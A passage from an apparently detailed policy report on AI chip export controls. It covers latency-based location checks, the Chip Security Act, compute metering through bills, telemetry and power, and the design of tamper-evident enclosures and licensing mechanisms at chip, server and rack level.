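Each accelerator has its own key, so it can sign its own responses whether it is on a card, in a server or in a rack. But it has no direct internet connection, so the challenge reaches it through the network port and ordinary processor of the computer around it. For 1,000 accelerators in eight-GPU servers, that means running the software on 125 computers. In a GB200 NVL72 rack, each compute tray is a separate computer with four accelerators, so the same number of accelerators requires about 250 installations, twice as many. Installing a program on 250 identical computers is still routine work.

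For enforcement, it is better for every chip to send its own reply than for one device to reply for the whole rack. A single device would keep replying after a technician removed a tray of chips, and using one would save very little, since 72 signed replies are a trivial amount of data.

A rack's internal connections could still help verify its location. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes a description of systems that continually confirm one another's presence, so that anyone moving one would have to move its neighbours too. These checks show that the machines are together, but not where they are. Unlike cards in separate servers, the accelerators in an NVL72 have permanent neighbours and already exchange data with them over NVLink. A landmark server could therefore time signals to a few accelerators and rely on the internal links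 to confirm that the rest are with them.

A chip's age matters more than the form in which it is sold. A100s cannot answer a location check because they lack attestation. The H100 can sign a challenge, as the prototype shows, but Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation on Hopper chips such as the H100 and can only monitor them. Of the hardware in the smuggling cases, the B200s and B300s could give Fleet Intelligence a signed reply, but the A100s, H100s and H200s could not. Nvidia also describes the service as being for data-centre GPUs, which appears to exclude the workstation cards that are easiest to carry.

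Boxed hardware has no power or network connection, so it cannot reply. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method shows little about where chips are between export and installation, which is when many of the diversions in the court cases allegedly took place. In the Supermicro case, the servers left for China without running at the buyer's site. If they had stayed offline afterwards, a landmark server would have recorded no reply rather than a reply from the wrong place.

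The missing replies would still have been informative, because the replica servers in the warehouse could not have signed anything. BIS would have had a list of several thousand accelerators that had not replied since delivery. To use such a list, an enforcer needs a deadline for the first reply, and the deadline must be longer for a rack than for a card or a server. An honest owner may take months to prepare the power and cooling for a rack, and none of its 72 accelerators will reply until then. During those months, the enforcer cannot tell from the missing replies whether the owner is waiting for a building or has sold the rack.

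### The Chip Security Act

No US rule requires a location check yet, but Congress is close to voting on one. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the backers of a matching House bill. The Act covered chips and computers in control list entries 3A090 and 4A090 and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

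The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. Its main provision, which Rehman quotes, says that within a year of enactment the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. The original bill allowed 180 days. Rehman considers a year far too long and suspects that industry pressure extended the deadline.

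The "chip tracking" law does not require a delay check. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the listed options include periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. Newsroom America also mentions company attestations, presumably statements by the company rather than signatures from a chip. Audits would be the obvious choice for data centres that stay off the internet for security reasons.

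Supporters disagree about who would choose the verification method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies could choose the method that suits them, while Rehman reads the provision as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. The wording supports Rehman's reading, because it requires the Secretary to impose a mechanism. But the provision does not appear to prevent the Secretary from accepting several methods, as CSET recommends for the first years.

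Under the text, a technique has to be feasible on the date of enactment, which favours firmware and inspections over anything that needs a new chip. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer. The duty arises when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already installed abroad until the owner sold or moved them. A dealer who re-exported old A100s would have to rely on something like an audit, because those chips cannot sign a challenge.

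In July 2026 lawmakers moved to include the bill and two other export control measures in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

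Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the three measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to Faisal, his was the last approval needed to attach them to the defence bill, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the text. But a chip measure can still be dropped at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to have the similar GAIN AI Act removed from that year's bill. If Congress enacts the current version this month, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

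### The industry's objections and the replies

The chip industry has argued that the technology is not ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill's requirements were "burdensome" and asked for a technical feasibility review first. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

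Nvidia belongs to that association, but Foster says it took a different view in private. Foster is a Democrat from Illinois and a former particle physicist who has designed chips. He told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the bill's requirements in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

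Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in this version of events, but it fits what Nvidia has done since. The company sells chips that can sign a challenge, has said that it is developing a delay-based check, and now requires some customers to run the monitoring software. Calling location verification "infeasible" is hard to defend for Blackwell and later chips, though "untested" is still fair, at least at the scale the bill envisages.

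Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* objects that tracking cannot work at scale because chips sit inside devices, which sit inside servers in complex data centres. This would be a serious problem for a radio tracker but is a minor one for a delay check, which uses the server's own network connection. The article's point that a chip's location means little without context is more persuasive. An accelerator in Malaysia that a customer in China uses remotely all day would pass every location test. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers that case, but an enforcer would need evidence beyond the chip's location to apply it.

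The other main objection is that buyers will not trust the chips. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that many potential buyers would be "rightly" uncomfortable with this level of surveillance. People in China, for example, also have more reason to invest in their own technology when American technology is hard to get. If other countries came to distrust American chips, Chinese suppliers such as Huawei could benefit.

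Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, apparently prompted in part by the American tracking proposals. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and that adding them would be a bad idea. Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* reported in March 2026 that Nvidia publicly opposed compulsory tracking, even though its own software would tell operators roughly where their Blackwell chips were.

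Supporters reply that the bill requires nothing like what China fears. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area). This keeps the Commerce Department from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it does not stop a manufacturer from adding one. CAIS Action Fund also stresses that companies, not the government, would have to prove where the chips are.

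A delay check also reveals less than Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, does. The landmark server needs only the chip's identity and response time, and it never handles the customer's data or model. Fleet Intelligence continuously sends Nvidia readings of each GPU's utilization and power draw, so a customer worried about surveillance has more reason to object to it than to a daily signed reply.

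Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the *Financial Times* that Amazon can say where a package is at any moment, so the most powerful AI hardware should have a chain of custody at least as good. But a courier tracks a parcel only until delivery, which for an accelerator is roughly when delay-based verification can begin.

The reassurance about kill switches may not last either. In 2025, Foster said he wanted regulators both to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require anyone operating an advanced GPU to have a licence, which the system would verify before the chip could connect.

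## Metering how much computation chips perform

An accelerator can stay in the data centre named on its licence and still do work that the licence forbids. Usage metering records how much computation the hardware has done, so that someone other than the owner can check it. An enforcer could use the record to check an owner's account of how the hardware was used, apply a limit written into a licence, or find training runs that a developer has to report.

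Some laws set reporting thresholds for training computation, though US export controls do not. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 regulates those who use more than 10²⁶. A 2023 US executive order also required reports above 10²⁶, until the government rescinded it in January 2025. These laws rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

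A training threshold counts all the operations in a run, while TPP measures speed. A data centre at the November 2026 rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. An operator can therefore break the rule without coming near a training threshold. To enforce the rule, BIS has to know how many accelerators serve which customers, but not how many operations the accelerators perform.

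### From rented hours to operations

Cloud providers already record most of what an auditor would need, because they charge by the accelerator-hour. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which a provider uses its allocation logs and bills to work out each customer's total:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the work actually achieves. It is always below 100 per cent because accelerators spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose that a customer trains a model on 1,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Together they perform

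1,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁸ operations per second

and reach 10²⁶ operations after 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years. The peak in the example is a round number. At the B200's 2.25 × 10¹⁵, the run would take 3.5 years.

The provider knows how many accelerators were used and for how many hours, but it may have to assume their utilisation. The table shows how much the compute estimate depends on that assumption.

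| Utilisation | Time for 1,000 accelerators to reach 10²⁶ | Operations in one year | Accelerators needed to reach 10²⁶ in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.3 years | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | about 25,700 |
| 30% | 4.2 years | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | about 17,100 |
| 40% | 3.2 years | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | about 12,900 |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | about 10,300 |

If an auditor assumes 40 per cent utilisation and the customer achieves 50 per cent, the auditor will estimate a run of 10²⁶ operations at 8 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The auditor can avoid this error by assuming 100 per cent utilisation, which no customer can exceed. On that assumption, 1,000 accelerators need at least 1.3 years to reach 10²⁶, so the auditor can ignore any shorter rental of that size. However, this method leaves the auditor with more customers to question.

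The length of the numbers used in training causes a larger error in estimates of computation based on bills. A customer who trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could finish in half the time at the same utilisation, and a bill does not show which length the customer used.

Under the proposal, providers would check their totals against all the hours they billed and report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. A customer could still divide its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium. It covers only rented hardware, and it counts a year of answering users' questions the same as a year of training.

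### What each reading shows

An enforcer needs readings from the hardware or its power supply to distinguish training from other work, or to check an owner that does not rent out its machines.

| Where | Reading | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Counts of operations and instructions | How much arithmetic the chip did | Which training run the work belonged to |
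| Accelerator | Memory use, utilisation, temperature, power | Whether the work resembles training | The exact number of operations |
| Server or rack | Power, and traffic between accelerators | Which chips are working together | What they are computing, and for whom |
| Whole site | Electricity | Roughly how much hardware is running | The kind of work and the type of chip |
| Cloud provider | Bills and allocation logs | Who rented how many accelerators, and for how long | How hard they worked, and any unbilled use |

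Nvidia's accelerators already report the readings in the second row through a standard software interface, which the company's fleet software also uses. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the runs that were not training. They then disguised training in 20 different ways and tested the classifier each time on a kind of disguise it had not seen. It still did well on most of them, but its accuracy was only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest.

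These results hold only if the owner cannot alter the readings. In an ordinary data centre, the owner controls the software that collects them and could invent readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 card. The auditor would own the probe, and its recordings bypass the owner's software. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they could distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy. Training is recognisable mainly by a brief drop in the chip's power draw when the computer updates the model.

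Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested each disguise with a detector built from examples of the other three. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a separate test for the weight update raised the share caught under the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

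A classifier of this kind has to recognise disguises that nobody has thought of yet. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a system that instead records only the work the owner declares and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200, it found all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. But the system depends on an honest and complete initial recording. Leaving out a type of permitted work is an obvious mistake because the alarm then usually sounds almost constantly, but if the owner corrupts the recording, the system can miss training without any sign of trouble. An inspector can guard against some of these failures by running known training and checking that the alarm sounds.

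A data centre's total power use can reveal a large training run. In each step of the run, which takes about a second, thousands of accelerators calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the periods without a large training run. The strongest disguise in the paper hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train an equally good model.

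That study used only simulated power data, because data-centre operators do not share real measurements. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so an electricity company's ordinary billing meter would be far too slow. Other computing work with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm.

### Why power is a poor measure of quantity

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Every operation uses energy, so it seems as though an inspector could divide a machine's energy use by the energy per operation. The relationship is

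power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

but the owner influences both the energy per operation and the overhead. The first depends on the length of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, among other things, and an outside meter shows none of these.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much hidden work this uncertainty allows on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, an inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the operations that the machine could perform at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use shorter numbers. This is a cautious upper limit, but one schedule hid at least 0.41 times that capacity while using the same energy as honest work. That is about as many operations as an entire training run at 40 per cent utilisation.

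The limit falls to 0.059 if the inspector can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the owner accepts several other restrictions. If the same share applied to the 1,000 accelerators in the example, their owner could hide at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a year, and would need more than 20 years to reach 10²⁶ in secret. An electricity meter is therefore useful for checking the amount of computation only if the inspector also has access to the work itself.

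### Published designs for a meter

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training without an operation counter. As Ansari describes the design, software built into each chip would regularly save the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and compute a short fingerprint of them. The chip would store the fingerprint or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later collect the logged fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a training record that accounts for them. The checks would run on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, so the inspectors would not take the model away. Shavit left a secure and efficient protocol to future work, and it is still unfinished.

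Scher and Thiergart built on this idea in 2024 with a method they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what each chip did, and the inspector re-runs some of the declared work to check the register. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. In the example above, 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million accelerator-hours, and 1,000 accelerators provide 8.8 million a year. If the inspector can account for 95 per cent of those hours, the rest would allow about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The method requires trusted computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

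A more direct approach is to read the counters that the chips already have. According to a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Ansari, the H100 counts its operations, instructions and memory accesses, as well as traffic over NVLink and to the rest of the server. Nvidia could adapt these counters and add a limit set by a licence. This is the cheapest design because the circuits already exist, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest owner. Engineers designed the counters for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. The counters also include operations that a chip repeats to save memory, so their total can exceed the number a developer calculates from the model's size.

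The most ambitious design adds a separate "guarantee processor" inside a protected enclosure, where it monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the accelerator. It could count operations without double-counting when many accelerators share a run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes this counting across several accelerators as a worked example, and the earlier *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* lists a cap on the total operations in a training run among the rules such a processor could apply. Nobody has published how much the accelerator would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another chip.

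Ansari rated the readiness of these approaches in April 2026. An approach is "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" if engineers could build one without fundamental research.

| Approach | Readiness | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and allocation logs | Currently deployable | Providers already keep them, but only for their own customers |
| Classifying work as training or not | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term | Tests reached 95% accuracy, but not against disguised work |
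| Measuring a site's power | Currently deployable for rough checks, near-term for identifying AI | Sites already have meters, but other heavy computing looks similar |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype built for this purpose |
| Guarantee processor | Requires research and development | Strong physical security could take several years |

Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberately disguised workloads or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Power and telemetry studies in the following months produced figures for both, which strengthens the case for the second and third approaches. The figures come from small experiments and simulations, so they do not yet justify a higher rating.

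The two designs at the bottom of the table are much further from deployment. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of a guarantee processor could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years. More than two years later, it is still not among the deployable methods. For now, enforcers who want to estimate how much computation chips have performed have to start from the bills.

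### One rack or nine servers

None of these experiments used a rack-scale system, but the way these systems are built suggests that using one would make a difference to some metering methods. It makes no difference to on-chip counters, because every accelerator has its own.

Metering power by the rack takes fewer meters than metering it by the server. An auditor would need 14 meters for 1,000 accelerators in racks of 72, compared with 125 in servers of eight. The rhythm of training should also be easier to detect in a rack's power draw. Kimpson and colleagues found that this rhythm changed a single A100's draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, because one accelerator has no others to wait for. When many accelerators pause together, the changes in their power draw add up in full, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. Going from eight accelerators to 72 should therefore make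 the rhythm about three times as large relative to those fluctuations.

Nine servers training one model pause together, just as the accelerators in a rack do, and a meter on the cable that feeds all nine would give the same improvement as a meter on a rack. The rack's advantage is that its accelerators already share a power supply. That advantage shrinks if the rack contains batteries or capacitors to smooth its demand on the grid, because the auditor then has to place the meter between them and the chips. If the operator divides the rack among several customers, the meter also gives a single reading that mixes their workloads.

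Traffic is easier to meter between separate servers, because an auditor could attach monitoring equipment to the ordinary network that connects them. In the NVL72, the same traffic stays on NVLink inside the rack, so the auditor would have to trust the rack's own counters or open it. A rack therefore makes it easier to tell that training is happening but harder to tell which chips took part. A faulty or falsified rack meter also conceals nine times as many chips as a faulty server meter.

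### Training spread over many sites

A developer may not need a large data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models training on many small groups of accelerators connected over the ordinary internet. Each group has no more computing power than 16 H100s, the strictest registration limit anyone has proposed. In the model, such a network could exceed the European and Californian training thresholds within two years, although no single site would have to register.

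The cost rises steeply with the size of the training run. Rahman estimates that reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times as much as training in one cluster. Reaching 10²⁶ would take $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would only be as good as one trained efficiently in one place with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Few organisations could afford this, and those that could would struggle to buy so many accelerators unnoticed.

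These predictions go far beyond what anyone has done. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of 10²⁶. Rahman also assumes that the sites work in sync and that the developer has enough good training data. The predictions for the lower thresholds are still hard to dismiss, because they require much less extrapolation.

Metering a training run spread across several sites requires adding up the operations each site contributes, and the total will miss any small site that has no meter. Rahman considers internet monitoring and limits on connection speed ineffective, and instead recommends chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work, and registration thresholds that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. A registry works well here because distributed training needs more hardware than training in a single cluster,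 which leaves more purchases to trace. The hardware's physical form helps much less, since 16 H100s fit in two ordinary servers.

### Privacy, trade secrets and false readings

Metering can reveal a company's business activities even if the inspector never sees its data. A rival could learn a good deal from just the date and size of a training run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance and that companies may worry about exposing their trade secrets.

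Supporters reply that a meter can work without access to the model, its training data or a customer's questions. That is true of the readings Rahman and Tajdari used, but a fast power probe might reveal information about the model. Other researchers have recovered the structure of AI models from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. An auditor can reduce this risk by recording less. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked nearly as well with only one in 256 of their measurements, so a regulator could require a slow probe and forbid the auditor from keeping the raw recordings. A bill or a yearly total reveals even less than a slow probe's readings.

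False readings are the harder problem, because they can come from either side. A dishonest owner can falsify its own software's reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) uses the timing and memory behaviour of calculations to look for evidence that holds even when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. The results indicate that a GPU is busy, but do not count its operations. An auditor's own probe is more reliable, but somebody has to install it on the owner's premises and probably watch over it there.

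Metering can raise false alarms against honest owners. Kimpson's system raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single GPU. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 1,000 GPUs would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour. No inspectorate could investigate them all, so an enforcer would have to combine readings over days or from many chips before acting. Kimpson and colleagues did this in their simulation of a whole data centre, and only about one honest site in a thousand set off an alarm in a day.

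Companies might accept these burdens in return for a larger market. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government that can check how chips are used may have less reason to restrict where they are sold. They add that it might need extremely high confidence in the checks before lifting any existing control, and no meter available in 2026 comes close to providing that confidence.

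## Choosing where to build a mechanism in: chip, server or rack

The owner of an accelerator can open the machine, change its software and remove parts, so a location check or a meter needs protection from the owner. Designers can build that protection into the die, the package or the board, or put it around a whole server or rack. A mechanism in the die goes wherever the chip goes, but new circuits take years to reach customers and can't be added to chips already sold. A sealed rack could be ready much sooner, but it doesn't protect an accelerator once someone removes it.

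### Chips that need permission to run

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes offline licensing, a way to control chips with circuits they already contain. An accelerator stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries its own number and allows a set quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.

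When the accelerator starts up, its firmware checks the licence's signature, the chip's identity and whether the chip has used the licence before. It then counts down the permitted cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner supplies another licence. The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about six days at 2 gigahertz. Owners could receive licences by email, so the scheme also works in data centres without an internet connection.

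A regulator can use a location check to learn that a chip may have gone missing, but the chip keeps working. Under offline licensing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for any chips an inspector couldn't find, and they would soon be useless to whoever had them.

Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and deploy it within about a year. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security functions, which reject unsigned or outdated firmware. Nvidia would therefore have to issue the firmware update itself, and the company says kill switches are a bad idea.

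The update could reach accelerators already sold, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests requiring installation by law or making it a condition of warranties and future purchases. That might work on a cloud company that buys from Nvidia every year. Someone running smuggled B300s in China has no warranty to lose and no reason to install the update. The update would therefore mainly help with machines that lawful owners divert later.

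Firmware is harder to alter than ordinary software, but a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might still defeat the scheme. Petrie expects such an attack to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

For stronger protection, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the licence check over thousands of small circuits in the die. Each of these "security blocks" controls some necessary arithmetic or data routing and disables it without a recent licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million to the 80 billion in an H100, or 0.5 per cent. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it can tolerate a few compromised chips.

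The regulator's keys then become a weak point. Anyone who stole them could unlock every chip, and if the regulator lost them, every chip would stop working permanently. Petrie proposes dividing the power to sign licences among several parties and keeping backups in different places.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

Offline licensing can stop a chip, but it does not show what the chip has been computing. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is proposed hardware that would check this and let the owner prove it to others. The early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) said that the check should be impractical to bypass without ruining the device, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

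*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) divides the design into a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the accelerator, for example through its memory, network traffic or power draw, and checks this against a rule, such as a cap on the size of a training run. If the accelerator has kept to the rule, the processor signs a certificate that the owner can show to a regulator without revealing the model or its data. Some versions could also stop the accelerator.

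For some checks, the processor would repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations, so Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip. Because it would still be much simpler than an accelerator, its designers could publish the plans, and outsiders could compare them with randomly chosen chips. The processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed it.

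The secure enclosure keeps the owner from interfering with the hardware. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one uses sensors to detect an intrusion as it happens, and can then erase secret keys or permanently disable the accelerator.

The guarantee processor needs an enclosure because an owner could otherwise disconnect it or feed it false readings. An enclosure alone would protect a machine but produce no evidence of how the owner used it. The enclosure's boundary also determines which readings an enforcer can trust and which connections need encryption. An enclosure around a single accelerator leaves its links to other accelerators exposed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent of its computing power. An enclosure around a whole rack would keep that traffic inside and largely avoid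 this overhead.

The guarantee processor can observe the most when it is built into the die, but Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for an outside developer to put it. The card sits between the server and the rest of the data centre, and an owner can replace it without changing the accelerators. Amazon already uses its own network cards in its NVL72 systems.

Placing the mechanism on the card is less useful in a rack, where traffic among the 72 accelerators never reaches the card. The card could also read the accelerators' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

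Building the processor into new accelerators would take even longer than designing it, because the old chips would remain in use. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add it to all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. They estimate that a separate project costing $10 million to $100 million could fit the parts to existing machines in two to four years if integration is straightforward.

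The goal in April 2025 was to deploy guarantee processors at large scale by 2027. That now looks out of reach, since a year later Ansari still classed them as needing research and development.

### Sealing one accelerator or 72

Manufacturers have sold secure enclosures for cryptographic processors for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US standard for such equipment. Engineers would have to adapt this technology to accelerators that each give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

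Dense hardware can fit roughly 1,000 accelerators in 14 racks, and sealing the racks takes far fewer enclosures than sealing each accelerator. Larger enclosures are also likely to be quicker to design, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or cabinet rather than fit a particular accelerator. Some data centres may want closed cabinets anyway. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protecting valuable models, calls for shielded rack enclosures. This shielding is meant to keep outsiders away from a model and would not stop the owner from opening the door, but a manufacturer could add seals or sensors to the same cabinet.

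Cooling makes the enclosure harder to build. If its wall runs between the chip and the cold plate, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the enclosure also surrounds the cold plate, coolant pipes have to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping a closed loop of liquid inside and passing only the heat through an exchanger in the wall. An air-cooled server needs openings for a large flow of air, so a liquid-cooled rack may be easier to seal in this respect.

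Repairs are a bigger problem for racks. If failures are independent and accelerators fail at the American supercomputing centre's rate of about 0.45 per cent a year, the chance that an enclosure will contain at least one failed accelerator is:

| Accelerators in the enclosure | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45% | 2% |
| 4 (one NVL72 compute tray) | 1.8% | 9% |
| 8 (one server) | 3.5% | 17% |
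| 72 (one rack) | 28% | 80% |

Technicians would have to open a rack more often than accelerator failures require, because cables, pumps and power supplies fail too. Each time, they would have access to all 72 accelerators, so an inspector would have to watch or check the contents afterwards. With 14 racks, accelerator failures alone would require four or five such visits a year. Servers would need about the same number of visits, but each visit would expose only eight accelerators.

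An owner could instead leave failed accelerators in place and buy a few spares in the same enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where chips pass data along a grid and a failed chip obstructs the data.

Sealing each compute tray looks like a better compromise. A technician could slide out a faulty tray, disconnect its coolant and put in another without exposing the other 68 accelerators. But if one accelerator failed, the owner would lose the use of all four in the tray, and someone would still have to open the tray to repair it. The cable-free Vera Rubin trays should need opening less often, but a seal would have to cover their plug-in modules or the whole tray.

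A tamper-responsive enclosure adds the risk of false alarms. If a faulty sensor disabled a sealed rack, the owner could lose the whole $3 million machine, not just one tray. Operators would be reluctant to accept that risk until the sensors had a long record of reliability.

Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. For export controls, tamper evidence works only while inspectors can reach the machine. A broken seal in a Malaysian data centre would give BIS a reason to investigate a company that wants to keep buying chips. Once the machine has reached a buyer in China who doesn't care about discovery, no inspector will see the seal, and only a mechanism that stops the accelerator would still help.

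The table compares the options at each level. The lead times are the designers' estimates, counted from when serious work begins.

| Level | Published proposals | Lead time | Hardware already sold | If someone removes parts | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing die, through firmware | Digital licences | About 6 months to develop, a year to deploy | Covered if owners install the update | Each chip still needs licences | As usual, with new licences for the replacement |
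| New circuits in the die | Security blocks or a guarantee processor | 1–4 years to add; 3.7–7.9 years including the replacement of older chips | Not covered | Each chip keeps the mechanism | As usual |
| Package | Guarantee processor on an extra die or in the memory; thin enclosure | Similar to new circuits in the die | Not covered | The package stays protected | Replace the whole package |
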